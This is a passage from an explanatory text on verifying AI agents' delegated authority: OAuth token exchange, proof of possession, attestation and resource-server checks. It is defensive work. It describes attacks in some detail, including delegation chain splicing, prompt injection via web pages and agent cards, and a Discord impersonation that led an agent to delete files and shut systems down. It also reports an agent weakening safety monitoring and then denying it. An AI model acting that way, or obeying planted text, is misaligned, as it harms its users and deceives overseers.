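Limits on a grant protect Ana only if a supplier can tell a real grant from a fake one. When a supplier receives an order from a sub-agent it has never dealt with, it needs evidence of who granted the authority, who holds it and what software is running.

| Question | Evidence | What the evidence leaves open |
|---|---|---|
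| Who granted this authority? | A signature on the grant | Whether the grant matches what the person wanted |
| Is the sender its rightful holder? | A fresh signature from a private key tied to the token | Who is steering the software that holds the key |
| What software is running? | A signed measurement of the software | How the software will behave |

A request can pass one of these tests and fail another. A thief who copies the ordering sub-agent's token has a genuine grant but is not its rightful holder. If the company running the agent swaps its language model, the right machine may still present the right token even though the agent's software has changed.

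### Who granted the authority?

The authorization server signs Ana's token with a private key, and each supplier checks the signature with the matching public key. Changing a single character, such as the 4 in 400, makes the check fail. A valid signature therefore shows that the holder of the private key issued this exact text, but not that Ana read it carefully. A faulty server could also sign a token she never approved.

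Ana signs nothing herself in this arrangement. She logs in and clicks a button, and the supplier relies on the server's record of what she approved. *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization* (Nelson, 2026) identifies the operator, the company that builds and runs the agent, as another weak spot. The operator turns Ana's wishes into instructions for the model. If it later changes those instructions, its logs may be the only record of what she agreed to.

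Under two proposals, the person granting authority would sign the delegation. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* describes three linked tokens. An ID token, which ordinary login systems already issue, identifies Ana. An agent token identifies the purchasing agent and can include its documentation and known limitations. Ana then signs a delegation token that sets out what the agent may do and when the permission ends. The delegation token refers to the other two, for example by including a hash of each, so nobody can pair her permission with a different agent.

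The paper gives a medical example of why the agent token might matter. A doctor's agent logs in to a telemedicine portal with basic credentials. The agent can read only text, but the portal treats it as having a doctor's full abilities and gives it records that include a specialist's video assessment. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks the agent's standard caveat. If the portal had received information about the agent's limitations, it could have requested that a human review the video.

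That only works if the description of the agent is true, and a signature shows only who made the description. When the agent's owner writes and signs it, the portal has only the owner's word, protected from changes by anyone else. A signature from an independent tester would be better evidence.

In Nelson's proposal, Ana signs a "delegation receipt" with her own key before the agent starts work. The receipt lists allowed and forbidden actions, the period when it is valid and a hash of the operator's instructions. It then goes into an append-only log, where entries can be added but not changed, to establish when it was issued. If the operator later gives the agent different instructions, their hash will not match the one Ana signed. The draft is an individual proposal, and Nelson's company, Authproof, offers a hosted version of the service.

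User signatures require Ana to keep a private key safe and to trust whatever program displays the receipt before she signs it.

### Two genuine tokens, one false chain

Once an agent hands work on, the supplier also needs evidence of the hand-over. In token exchange, the purchasing agent submits a subject token for Ana and an actor token for the sub-agent. In the new token that the authorization server issues, the latest actor encloses the earlier ones:

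```
{
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "ordering-sub-agent",
    "act": { "sub": "purchasing-agent" }
  }
}
```

The outermost actor, here the ordering sub-agent, is the one making the request. Under the standard by Jones and colleagues, services must base access decisions only on the token's top-level fields and this current actor, and earlier actors are "informational only".

*Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)*, a report sent to the OAuth working group in February 2026, describes how to obtain a valid token for a delegation chain that never existed. The server validates the two incoming tokens separately, and the standard does not require it to check that they come from the same job.

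Suppose that Ana's colleague Ben uses an accounting agent, which delegates some of its work to a refund agent. The suppliers let the refund agent change payment details. The attack could then run as follows:

1. An attacker takes control of the purchasing agent, which holds a valid token for Ana's job.
2. The attacker obtains a credential for the refund agent. It may be sitting in a shared log, or an accomplice who controls the refund agent may simply have it log in and pass on the result.
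3. The purchasing agent requests an exchange, with Ana's token as the subject token and the refund agent's credential as the actor token.
4. The server finds both tokens valid and signs a new one, in which the refund agent acts for Ana at the purchasing agent's request.

Neither Ana nor Ben approved that combination, but the supplier sees a real signature and familiar names. In one of the report's own scenarios, a software company has an agent that can roll back its live systems. The agent normally works only within an incident process that requires extra approvals. A spliced chain makes it look as if a routine software release authorised the rollback.

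According to the report, auditors and policy software use the history of earlier actors, for example to count hand-overs or to establish whether a person was involved, even though the rule treats those actors as informational only. The rule also doesn't cover this attack, because the refund agent is the current actor in the spliced token, and services are supposed to take the current actor into account.

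A better defence of the standard is that it lets a server authenticate whoever requests an exchange and decide who may receive a delegation. The weakness therefore affects servers that accept any two valid tokens. The report derives the attack from the text of the standard and does not demonstrate it on a live system. It cites a related flaw in Microsoft's Entra ID login service, patched in July 2025, in which a back-end service accepted actor tokens without checking which customer organisation they came from.

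The simplest proposed fix uses `may_act`, an optional field already in token exchange. Ana's token would list the agents allowed to act next, and the server would refuse to add the refund agent. But someone has to know the helper agents in advance, and agents often choose them during the job. The fix also fails if an attacker controls one of the listed agents.

The report also proposes requiring the intended recipient of one hand-over to be the actor in the next, by adding an audience field to each actor entry. This would mean changing the standard, because Jones and colleagues exclude audience fields from actor entries. A server could instead compare the audience of the whole subject token with the identity in the actor token. The purchasing agent would then need a new token intended for the refund agent before completing the splice, and the server could apply its own policy to the request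 for that token.

Several drafts from 2026 add signed records of each hand-over. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose in *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* that the authorization server sign a record of who delegated to whom and when, which can also include the limits. They recommend that the delegating agent sign it too, so that a compromised server cannot invent a hand-over and the agent cannot later deny one. An April 2026 draft at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) links signed receipts so that a supplier can check earlier steps without relying only on the server that issued the latest token. In *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), the actors sign proofs of their own steps.

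Adding more signatures does not establish that an agent was allowed to delegate. A compromised purchasing agent can sign a valid record that hands Ana's job to the refund agent. The record would help an investigator trace the hand-over to the purchasing agent, but preventing it requires a rule at the server or a decision by a person. Liu and colleagues let the server stop and ask Ana, for example when a job goes to an agent for the first time.

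### Binding the permission to the request

Splicing works because two documents can each be valid without belonging together. The same problem can arise when a system signs a permission separately from the request that relies on it, as the deployed system in the threat model by Bucci and colleagues did.

In Ana's case, the permission might allow orders at Supplier A, and the request might ask for toner delivered to the office. If the supplier checks each signature but not the connection between them, an attacker can keep the permission and attach a request for delivery to another address. A single signature over both documents prevents this:

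```
before:   sign(permission)     sign(request)
after:    sign(permission + request)
```

An agent can use one access token for many orders, so the authorization server cannot sign the token together with each future order. The agent can instead sign each request together with a hash of the token, which lets the supplier confirm that the request and token belong together. If the token is also tied to the agent's key, the same signature shows that the sender is the token's rightful holder.

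### Is the sender the rightful holder?

Such a signature is called proof of possession, because it shows that the sender has a particular private key. Fett, Campbell and colleagues define a version for ordinary web requests in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*. The purchasing agent's software creates a key pair and keeps the private key. When it asks for a token, it sends the public key with a signed proof, and the authorization server ties the token to that key, for example by writing the key's fingerprint into the token.

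For every later request, the software must sign a new proof containing the web address, the type of request, the time, a unique identifier and a hash of the token. The supplier can also require a nonce, an unpredictable value it recently sent to the agent. The supplier then checks the signature and compares the public key with the fingerprint in the token.

Suppose a fault at Supplier A exposes Ana's token in a log file, and a thief copies it.

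| What the thief tries | Outcome if the supplier requires DPoP |
|---|---|
| Sending the token alone | Refused, because there is no proof |
| Signing a proof with a new key | Refused, because the key doesn't match the fingerprint |
| Writing the new key's fingerprint into the token | Refused, because the change breaks the server's signature |
| Sending a copied proof to Supplier B | Refused, because the proof is for Supplier A's address |
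| Sending a copied proof to Supplier A again | Refused if the supplier tracks used identifiers, or after the proof expires |

Protection at Supplier B matters because Supplier A receives the token in every request and, if dishonest, could try to use it at Supplier B. Limiting each token to one audience would also prevent this misuse, but Fett and colleagues report that many deployments have found that too cumbersome. The last attempt in the table can succeed when several servers share one address but not a list of used identifiers, because a copied proof may then work for the seconds or minutes until it expires.

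A thief could also prepare proofs in advance, because the client's software sets the time on each one. Fett and colleagues give the example of a bank employee who creates future-dated proofs on a bank computer and later uses them on another machine, outside the bank's audit controls. Requiring each proof to include a nonce chosen by the server prevents this, because the employee cannot predict the nonce.

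DPoP does not sign the contents of the request, so someone who could alter an order after it left the encrypted connection could change 90 euros to 390 without invalidating the proof. Fett and colleagues chose this design to keep the system simple, and they rely on TLS, the encryption used for web connections, to protect the contents. They also let developers add information to the proof, and adding a hash of the order would give the supplier the same protection as the joint signature in Bucci and colleagues' case.

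In a normal TLS connection, only the server has to prove its identity. In *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*, Campbell, Bradley and colleagues have the client, here the agent, also present a certificate and prove that it holds the private key. The authorization server ties the access token to a hash of that certificate. When the agent connects to a supplier, the supplier compares the hash with the certificate on the connection and must reject the request if they differ. Someone who steals only the token can't use it, because they don't have the agent's private key.

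Mutual TLS makes the proof part of the connection, so there is no separate proof to copy or prepare. It is less convenient for browser-based software because certificates are awkward for users there. Before it sees the token, the supplier also has to decide whether to ask for a certificate, so it may need a separate address for agents that use mutual TLS.

Both methods stop a thief who has the token but not the key. They are much weaker against an attacker who controls the agent. Fett and colleagues acknowledge that malicious code inside a client can get new proofs signed while the client is online, even if the hardware prevents anyone from copying the key. With a language model, the attacker may not need any code. A sentence on a price page can lead the purchasing agent to order 300 euros' worth of unwanted paper, and the agent's software will sign the order. The proof of possession is valid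 because the rightful holder did send the request, so Ana must rely on the limits in her grant.

### How a program gets its identity

Proof of possession is reliable only if the right program received the key. Sub-agents may start and stop within seconds, so nobody can install their keys by hand. SPIFFE is an open standard for giving identities to running programs, which it calls workloads. *SPIRE Concepts* describes SPIRE, an implementation of SPIFFE that checks both the machine and the program before it issues an identity.

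A central server first confirms which machine it is dealing with. A helper program on that machine then examines the program asking for an identity. According to Evertrust, a security vendor, the helper can use evidence such as the packaged image the program runs from, its service account, or an identity document from the cloud provider. If the evidence matches a registered entry, the server signs a document with a name such as `spiffe://office.example/ordering`. The ordering sub-agent does not have to describe itself, because the helper observes it from outside.

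The identity document can be a certificate or a token. SPIFFE recommends certificates where possible, because an attacker who intercepts a token can replay it. A token may be the only option when there is a proxy between the two programs.

An attacker who steals a workload's private key can also impersonate it, according to the Cloud Native Computing Foundation's *SPIFFE/SPIRE Security Self-assessment*. The remedy is to make keys expire quickly. The typical default is one hour, according to Evertrust, which is still long enough for an automated attacker to send thousands of requests.

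A SPIFFE identity can also cover more than one agent. If the purchasing agent runs both sub-agents inside one program, the helper treats them as a single workload and gives them one identity. The supplier then cannot use that identity to tell the sub-agent that may place orders from the one that may only read prices.

### Remote attestation

SPIFFE relies on the operating system and the cloud platform to report accurately what is running. Remote attestation is designed to provide evidence even when the supplier does not trust the machine's administrator. The Internet Engineering Task Force published a general architecture for it in 2023, known as RFC 9334. Applied to the ordering sub-agent, the process has four steps:

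1. **Measurement.** As the sub-agent's program loads, protected hardware computes a hash of its code and settings.
2. **Signature.** The hardware signs the measurement with a key that should never leave the chip. It includes a fresh random number, so that nobody can reuse an old measurement.
3. **Verification.** A separate service, the verifier, confirms that the key belongs to genuine hardware and compares the measurement with a list of approved values.
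4. **Result.** The verifier signs its conclusion, and the supplier uses it to decide whether to accept the order.

The supplier can forward the evidence to the verifier, or the sub-agent can get a signed result from the verifier beforehand and show it to each supplier, like a passport. The protected hardware is often a trusted execution environment, a part of the processor designed to hide its contents from the rest of the machine, including the operating system.

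### Tying a grant to a particular model

Nelson's draft applies measurement to the language model, so that Ana's permission is valid only for the configuration she authorised. The measurement combines five items:

```
measurement = SHA-256( model name ‖ model version ‖ hash of system prompt
                       ‖ hash of runtime settings ‖ hash of receipt )
```

SHA-256 is a standard hash function, and the double bars mean the items are joined end to end. The system prompt is the operator's standing instructions to the model. Including the receipt's hash prevents the operator from reusing the measurement for another grant.

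The operator signs the measurement when Ana grants her permission. Just before the agent acts, the software computes it again and blocks the action if the two values differ.

| Change after Ana signs | Response under the draft |
|---|---|
| The operator selects a different model | Block |
| The operator edits the system prompt | Block |
| The operator changes the runtime settings | Block |
| The provider releases a new version under the same model name | Block, or stop until Ana approves the update |
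| Somebody alters the model but keeps its name and version | The formula does not detect the change |

The final row shows a serious gap. The formula includes the model's name and version but not its weights, the numbers set during training that determine how the model responds. Nelson's own example of the threat is an operator who secretly substitutes a retrained variant of the approved model. If that variant has the same name and version, the five items are the same. Detecting it would require hardware that measures the weights.

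When the purchasing agent sends text to a model hosted on another company's computers, the operator's hardware can measure the program that makes the call and the model name it requests, but not the model that produces the response. To prove which model that was, the provider would have to attest its own machines and link that evidence to each response.

Strict matching can also stop legitimate work. If an operator included today's date in its system prompt, the hash would change every day, so the operator would have to keep such details outside the measured text. Similarly, the draft separates updates by the provider from changes by the operator because providers sometimes replace the model behind a fixed name without any action by the operator.

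### What a measurement cannot establish

Nelson acknowledges that a matching measurement does not prove that a model is safe, aligned or correctly configured. Nobody can predict a language model's behaviour from its weights and system prompt the way a reviewer can often predict a conventional program's behaviour from its code. A language model's output also depends on what it reads during the job, so an instruction planted on a supplier's page can change its actions without changing anything that was measured.

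A measurement is more useful when it links the running software to earlier tests. If an independent evaluator has tested a model with a particular prompt and set of tools, a matching measurement can show that the agent placing Ana's order has the same configuration. The supplier or the authorization server can then judge whether those tests are relevant to purchasing.

Attackers can also compromise the hardware. In the autumn of 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, that place a small device between a processor and its memory. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that Intel processors use to sign attestations. TEE.fail did so on servers with current DDR5 memory, using equipment that cost less than 1,000 dollars. Someone with such a key can sign any measurement, so a verifier could receive a correctly signed report of approved software from a machine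 running something else.

These attacks require physical access to the machine, and Intel and AMD do not claim that their products protect against them. They are a small concern if the adversary is a remote thief. They matter more for Nelson's proposal, which is meant to hold the operator to account, because the operator may own the machine. The evidence is more convincing if an independent company runs the data centre and keeps the operator away from the hardware, though Ana and the supplier then have to trust that company.

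### Identifying agents without exposing people

This evidence also gives the supplier information about Ana. A full delegation chain may show which agents her office uses and which companies run them. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* suggests sharing a summary of the agent's goal so that a service can guide the agent, but that summary could reveal what the office plans to buy. If both suppliers receive the same identifier for Ana, they can combine their records. Nelson's receipts contain the user's public key, so anyone reading a public log that displayed them in full could link all of one person's delegations.

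Identity checks can also spread to services that did not need them before. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* proposes that online spaces for people admit agents that can show a link to a verified human. This would help keep out large numbers of anonymous bots, but everyone who sends an agent would have to prove something about themselves. A credential that proves only that a real person is involved would disclose less than a name or an official document.

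Jones and colleagues advise putting only necessary data in a token, encrypting the token when the client should not see its contents, and using a pseudonym where possible. Supplier A needs to know that the grant is valid and that the office will pay, but it may not need Ana's name. The authorization server could give each supplier a different pseudonym for her, which would make the suppliers' records harder to combine.

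Another option is a verifiable credential, a signed set of statements that can let its holder reveal some and withhold others. The purchasing agent could show Supplier A the part of its grant that concerns Supplier A without revealing that Ana also buys from Supplier B. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* notes that such credentials can also reduce dependence on a central login provider, which could otherwise record which services the agent uses. But ordinary login systems have better-tested tools for renewing and revoking credentials, so the paper predicts that combining the two will often be most practical. It also recommends separate credentials for work and private life, so that an agent cannot use information from office documents to fill in a personal form.

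Prasad and colleagues define versions of their actor chain that disclose every actor, a selection of them or only the current one. Hiding part of a chain can make splicing harder to detect. *Delegation Chain Splicing in OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange (RFC 8693)* notes that, with today's tokens, a chain with a step removed for privacy looks the same as one an attacker assembled. It recommends replacing each hidden step with a signed statement that it was removed. The supplier could then confirm that the chain is unbroken without learning who took every step.

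Remote attestation allows a similar trade-off. A detailed measurement can reveal exact software versions, which would help an attacker who knows of a flaw in one of them. If the verifier passes on only its conclusion, the supplier learns that the software is approved and nothing more.

Someone must still be able to identify Ana if an order leads to a dispute. With pseudonyms, the authorization server usually does this, using a list that links each pseudonym to a person. The suppliers learn less about her, but a break-in at that server could expose the delegations of everyone who uses it.

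## How a resource server checks a delegation

When the ordering sub-agent sends an order to Supplier A, the supplier can verify some of the information using proof such as the signed token and a fresh signature from the sub-agent's key. The rest is the sub-agent's unverified description of itself. A safe check uses only the verified information to decide whether to grant access.

### Claims that cannot justify access

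| Unproven information | Who can write it |
|---|---|
| The agent's name, such as "Ana's purchasing agent" | Anyone |
| The browser identification string, a line of text that identifies the client software | Whoever runs the client software |
| A published agent card, which describes an agent's skills | Whoever controls the web address |
| A stated purpose, such as "restocking toner" | The agent, perhaps repeating text it has read |
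| A statement that Ana has approved the order | The agent, perhaps repeating text it has read |

A supplier may use this information to refuse a request but never to grant one. If a program identifies itself as a price scraper and the supplier bans scrapers, the supplier can safely believe it, because a false statement would harm only the sender, whereas one that led the supplier to accept an order would harm Ana.

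*Agent Authorization Profile (AAP) for OAuth 2.0* (Cruz, 2026), an individual proposal to the Internet Engineering Task Force, lets a service temporarily block an agent after repeated violations. If the supplier blocked agents by unproven name, an attacker could shut out Ana's agent by sending bad requests under its name. The block should therefore apply to an identity that the sender has proved, such as its key.

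*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes how an experimenter on Discord, a chat service, changed their display name to match that of an agent's owner. In the original channel, the agent checked the account's user ID and detected the trick. In a different channel, it accepted the false owner and complied with requests to shut down the system, delete files and reassign administrator access. A single case study can't establish a failure rate, but this one illustrates the risk of leaving an identity check to a model's judgement when ordinary software can make the same check on every request.

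Agent cards come from the Agent2Agent protocol, which Google released in April 2025. An organisation publishes a card so that other agents can decide whether to give its agent work, and those agents usually pass the card's text to their language models. In *We Have All the Cards*, Guirao Aguilera, Misra and López-Morales (2026) probed 36.1 million internet domains and collected 310 valid cards. Two reviewers judged 282 of them benign, 27 suspicious and one malicious. The malicious card contained an instruction that its product "should be the top recommendation". The reviewers judged only the text, so the figures measure manipulative content, not how often somebody publishes a card under another organisation's name.

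The protocol lets organisations sign their cards, but a company can sign an exaggerated description of its own agent. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues also had nine language models screen the cards. GPT-5.5 flagged 89 percent of the 28 suspicious or malicious cards and 5 percent of the benign ones, while Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged all 28 but also 46 percent of the benign ones. Such screening can help an agent avoid a dubious helper, but a card that passes is still an unproven description and does not justify giving the helper access.

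Agents can also misreport what they have done. In October 2026, OpenAI described an agent that had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then denied doing so. *Agent-ZTA* (2026), a design for systems in which several agents share work, therefore gives no authority to an agent's report of its own security status in access decisions.

Stated purposes are harder to classify. Under Cruz's proposal, the authorization server writes a purpose into the token, and the service must reject requests that clearly fall outside it. The agent cannot change the purpose later and still needs a specific permission even when a request matches it, so the purpose can only narrow access. Applying it still takes judgement, since one supplier might count a coffee machine as office supplies and another might not. The system for coding agents in *Names Are Not Objects* (Commey, 2026) avoids this difficulty by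 never using an agent's stated intent to authorise anything. It logs the intent and shows it to human reviewers. A persuasive description could still lead a reviewer to approve a harmful request, and Commey says the system does not protect against that risk.

### The check in ten steps

Hassan and Cruz each set out rules for checking a request. Combined with Commey's treatment of objects, they give a procedure that Supplier A could follow:

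1. Verify every signature in the delegation chain, back to a key the supplier already trusts. Without this step, an attacker can simply write a grant.
2. Confirm that the token's audience is Supplier A. Without this step, another service that has received a token from Ana's agent can use it here.
3. Check the start and end times of every link. Skipping this lets an attacker use an old token found in a log or a backup.
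4. Verify the proof of possession and confirm that it is new. Skipping this lets a thief use a copied token, or send a copied order again.
5. Check that every link is at least as narrow as the one before it. Otherwise the ordering sub-agent can write itself a limit of 900 euros.
6. Check that the grant is still in force. Otherwise a compromised agent can keep buying after Ana has withdrawn her permission.
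7. Establish which account, goods, delivery address and total the order really involves, and compare them with the limits in the grant. Otherwise an attacker can hide a forbidden order behind an acceptable name or a false total.
8. Apply the supplier's own policy and Ana's current rights. Otherwise somebody who has lost the right to buy can continue through an agent.
9. Carry out exactly the order that passed these checks. If the supplier reads the basket again afterwards, an attacker can change it in between.
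10. Record the grant, the request, the decision and the result. Without a record, whoever misused the grant can deny it.

The first step works only if the trusted key comes from the supplier's own configuration. If the supplier accepted a key enclosed with the request, an attacker could sign a false grant, enclose the matching public key and pass the check. Hassan forbids accepting enclosed keys. He also has the service reject a chain that is too long before examining its contents, since an attacker could otherwise send thousands of links and keep the server busy verifying them.

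The procedure in Hassan's own draft has no separate step for checking the audience or revocation. Cruz's draft requires both checks, although the revocation check applies only where a system for it exists. Hassan treats a delegation with no expiry as expired, so an issuer who leaves the expiry out by mistake cannot create a permanent grant. Cruz tolerates clock differences of up to five minutes, so a supplier might accept an order at 17:04 on Friday under a delegation that expired at 17:00.

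In step 7, the supplier has to work from its own records, because an order may state a total of 90 euros while listing goods that cost 390. The supplier should calculate the total from its own price list and decide for itself what type of action the agent is requesting. In Hassan's draft, the type depends on the request's HTTP method. GET counts as reading, PUT and DELETE count as changes that have the same effect if repeated, and POST counts as an action that may have a further effect each time it is repeated.

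This classification is cautious. Hassan surveyed 292 operations in the CAMARA catalogue of software interfaces and found that 57 of the 138 POST operations had names suggesting they only read information. If Supplier A's price search uses POST, the read-only price sub-agent cannot use it by default. The draft lets the supplier publish a signed list that marks the search as a read, if the grant allows services to rely on such a list.

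The order of the steps matters too. Hassan places the supplier's own policy last, so that it is never applied to unverified claims, and rejects any arrangement in which a later success could mask an earlier failure. His draft requires one identical response to every failure, because an attacker who learns which check failed knows what to work on next. Cruz permits broad error codes but forbids details such as the size of a limit. Both rules make it harder for honest agents to correct a refused request. An ordering sub-agent that receives only a refusal cannot tell whether to reduce the order or request a new token. Under Cruz's rules, the details go into the service's log, where the supplier's staff can find them.

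### Why services must not forward tokens

Suppose Supplier A uses a separate delivery company and needs to book a delivery for Ana. Forwarding the token that came with her order would be quickest, but if the delivery company applies step 2, it will refuse the token because its audience is Supplier A.

Supplier A should use token exchange to obtain a new token with the delivery company as its audience and permission for one delivery. The new token can record that Supplier A made the booking, and Ana can withdraw that token separately. If the delivery company instead accepted forwarded tokens meant for other services, any shop that had ever received a token from Ana's agents could book deliveries in her name. The delivery company could not distinguish a booking she wanted from one the shop had invented.

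Proof of possession would also stop Supplier A from using the token elsewhere, but a bearer token has only the audience check.

Users also forward their own OAuth tokens, pasting them into an agent's prompt so that it can act as them. *Delegated Authority Evaluations* (Zagidulin and Caballero, 2026), a draft from the Decentralized Identity Foundation, calls this increasingly common. An audience check does not catch it, because the agent uses the token at the service it was meant for, but a proof-of-possession check does, as long as the agent lacks the user's key. The draft recommends keeping proof-of-possession keys outside the agent, in a more predictable program that signs on its behalf, because a cleverly written prompt may extract any secret the agent holds.

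### Three requests from Ana's agents

On Wednesday morning the ordering sub-agent has a token for Supplier A. The chain contains the purchasing agent's limit of 400 euros and the sub-agent's limit of 150. The sub-agent orders toner for 90 euros and then paper for 180. An attacker copies the toner request, including its proof of possession, and sends it to Supplier B.

| Steps | Toner, 90 euros, Supplier A | Paper, 180 euros, Supplier A | Copied toner request, Supplier B |
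|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Signatures | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 2. Audience | Pass | Pass | Refuse: the token is for Supplier A |
| 3–6. Times, proof, narrowing, status | Pass | Pass | Not reached |
| 7. Actual order and limits | Pass: 90 is within 150 | Refuse: 180 exceeds 150 | Not reached |
| 8. Supplier's policy and Ana's rights | Pass | Not reached | Not reached |
| 9. Action | Supplier places the order | None | None |
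| 10. Record | Order and decision | Refusal | Refusal |

The paper order would be within the purchasing agent's limit, so a supplier that checked only the first link would accept it.

The copied request contains only genuine signatures, so it passes step 1. If Supplier B did not check the audience, the request would still fail the proof-of-possession check at step 4.

### When the credential leaves out part of the policy

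A supplier can follow all ten steps and still accept an order that Ana has forbidden. This happens when a limit disappears before the credential reaches the supplier. Zhou and Zhang state the condition that prevents it:

```
α( E( M(P) ) ) ⊆ ⟦P⟧
```

P is the policy Ana approved, and M(P) is the set of credentials and rules that implement it. E(M(P)) is the set of all effects those controls allow. The function α restates these effects in the policy's terms, and ⟦P⟧ is the set of effects the policy permits. In words, the controls must not allow anything the policy forbids.

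A token with the single scope "orders" fails this condition if the policy permits only orders of up to 150 euros for delivery to the office. The token also allows a 390-euro order to a private address, which is outside ⟦P⟧, and at step 7 the supplier has no spending limit or permitted address to check the order against.

The condition allows limits that are stricter than the policy, but not looser. If a supplier's software cannot express a limit of 150 euros and uses 100 instead, it will block some orders that Ana wanted, but it will not break her policy. The condition also does not cover whether the written policy matches what Ana wanted. If she typed 1,500 by mistake, the controls could preserve that figure exactly. Zhou and Zhang recommend showing people the exact limits they are approving and recording that version for later checks.

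Services can interpret the same credential differently, even if it contains every limit. Cruz's draft has two rules that can conflict when a token has several entries for the same action: a request is authorised if any entry allows it, and the service must use the first entry that matches the action. Suppose the first entry allows orders of up to 150 euros to any address, and the second allows orders of up to 400 euros to the office. A service that tries every entry will accept a 300-euro order to the office, but one that stops at the first entry will refuse it.

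Software can test Zhou and Zhang's condition only if the policy and the effects can be expressed in a sufficiently simple logical language, α omits no effect, and the agent cannot bypass the controls. If the policy limits a running total, the comparison has to cover the whole sequence of orders, because orders that are acceptable individually may together exceed the limit.

Checking a delegation also requires knowing what a service's operations do. Zhou and Zhang suggest "effect contracts", which would list the resources an operation may use, the data it may send and to whom, and what it may change. Suppose Supplier A alters its ordering service so that each purchase of toner also starts a monthly subscription. The operation keeps the same name and accepts the same arguments, so an old token still appears to fit. With an up-to-date contract, the supplier could detect that Ana never approved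 subscriptions. It would miss the change if the contract were outdated, and it would block legitimate orders if the contract listed effects the operation cannot have.

### When the object checked differs from the object used

Limits refer to resources by name, so a server that compares names carelessly can allow access to the wrong resource. In Cruz's draft, for example, allowing a web domain also allows its subdomains, so `shop.example.org` passes when the list contains `example.org`. A check that only looked at whether the name ends in those characters would also accept `notexample.org`, which could belong to anyone.

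Commey traces many attacks on coding agents to this gap between names and objects. In one disclosed case, six coding assistants wrote to what looked like a project file but was a symbolic link, a name that redirects to another file, in this case one in the user's home directory. The approval dialogs showed only the link's name, so even a user who read them carefully would have approved a write to the wrong file. In another case, an agent's list of safe commands included one for viewing a software project's history. An attacker added an option that made the command write to a configuration file, and the next routine command ran the attacker's program.

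Commey's system, Zero-Trust Agent Cells (ZTAC), confines the agent so that it can reach files, programs and the network only through a separate program called a broker. The broker works out which object a request refers to and decides whether the agent may use that object. When the broker opens a file for reading, it compares the file system's internal identifier for that file with the one it approved, and stops if they differ. Each human approval covers a particular agent, request and object, and works only once. If somebody approves a change to a project and the agent then alters the change, the approval no longer applies.

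In a test with 74 attacks, 66 succeeded against a simple list of allowed tools, and 56 succeeded when Commey added the type of sandbox that existing coding agents use. Two succeeded against ZTAC, both by hiding a secret in traffic to a permitted address. ZTAC held another 14 for human review, so their outcome depended on the reviewer. It completed 43 of 46 legitimate operations but only four of seven longer workflows, which suggests that a few refusals can stop a whole job. Commey designed both the system and the attacks, and found eight flaws in ZTAC in the process. Seven were gaps between names and objects, the error ZTAC is supposed to prevent.

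For Ana's order, the name might be "default delivery address". If the supplier checks that entry and then looks it up again when it prints the label, an attacker who changes the entry in between will receive the toner. The supplier should look up the address once, check it, and send the parcel to the address it checked.

Security engineers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use error. *Mind the Gap* (Lilienthal and Hong, 2025) looked for it in 66 tasks from an existing set of agent tests covering banking, travel, workplace messaging and office work. In 56 of them, the correct sequence of steps read some information and later relied on it not having changed. These were opportunities for an attack, not successful attacks. Later work on browser agents built on *Mind the Gap*. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field,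 that work found the same error in ten open-source agents, because a web page can change between an agent's plan and its action.

Lilienthal and Hong tested three defences with GPT-4o. Fusing two tool calls into one shortened the gap most, cutting the average delay between them from 1.7 seconds to 0.07 in a workplace messaging test. With all three defences, the share of runs containing a vulnerable sequence fell from 12 to 8 percent. GPT-4o is now an old model, but the gap comes from making two separate calls, so a better model would not remove it.

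A resource server can detect changes to its data more reliably than the agent can because it controls that data. The ordering sub-agent could send the price it saw along with its order, and Supplier A could compare that price with the current one and accept the order in a single operation. If the price had risen from 90 euros to 140, the supplier would refuse the order, even though 140 euros is still within the sub-agent's limit.

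### Deciding from a token or from a central graph

The supplier can get most of its information about Ana's grant from the token, or it can ask a central server that holds the current policy. As a compromise, it can keep a local copy of that policy.

| | Token alone | Central server | Local copy of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | No network request | One query for each decision | No network request |
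| Freshness | As of signing | Current, once the server has the change | As of the last update |
| If the central server fails | Decisions continue until tokens expire | Decisions stop | Decisions continue with ageing information |

Zagidulin and Caballero compare which servers must be reachable at each stage in several systems. A supplier can verify a self-contained signed token with only a stored copy of the authorization server's public keys. But in every design they examined, checking for revocation depends on an online system. A supplier that relies on local verification alone will therefore keep accepting the token until it expires, even if Ana has withdrawn the grant.

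A central server can store permissions as a relationship graph, in which points represent people and resources, and connections represent rights. Ibrahim and Li add agents to such graphs. An agent may open a folder only if it has an active session in the right part of the organisation and a chain of delegations connects it to a person who may open the folder. If Ana's employer removed her purchasing rights from such a graph, her agents would lose theirs at the next check, and nobody would have to find their tokens.

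Ibrahim and Li measured how long checks take on synthetic data modelled on Google Drive and Slack. Their largest test had 1,000 users, 500 agents and about 786,000 relationships. The median check took just under 7 milliseconds, 1.3 times as long as in the same system without agents. The mean was 2.2 times as long, which indicates that a minority of checks were much slower. Unlike the baseline tests, the tests with agents included updates to the graph, which may account for part of the difference.

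These times would barely affect an office purchase, but they were measured on a single computer and leave out the network delay between two companies. Ibrahim and Li also assume one central trust domain, and they did not test what happens when the server fails. Ana's suppliers are separate businesses, so each would have to query a server that her office trusts, and that server would see every purchase her agents tried to make.

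A graph can also fail to distinguish between an agent's jobs. Ibrahim and Li prove that whenever their system lets an agent use a resource, some authorised person has delegated authority to it, but they do not prove that the agent is working for that person at the time. If the same agent serves both Ana and her colleague Ben, an instruction planted in Ana's material could lead it to open Ben's files, and the check would pass because the graph contains a valid chain from Ben. Zagidulin and Caballero argue that identity-based systems remain open to this problem, known as the confused deputy, and that the permission itself should specify both the action and the resource. Giving the agent a separate identity for each job would also help, but would make the graph larger.

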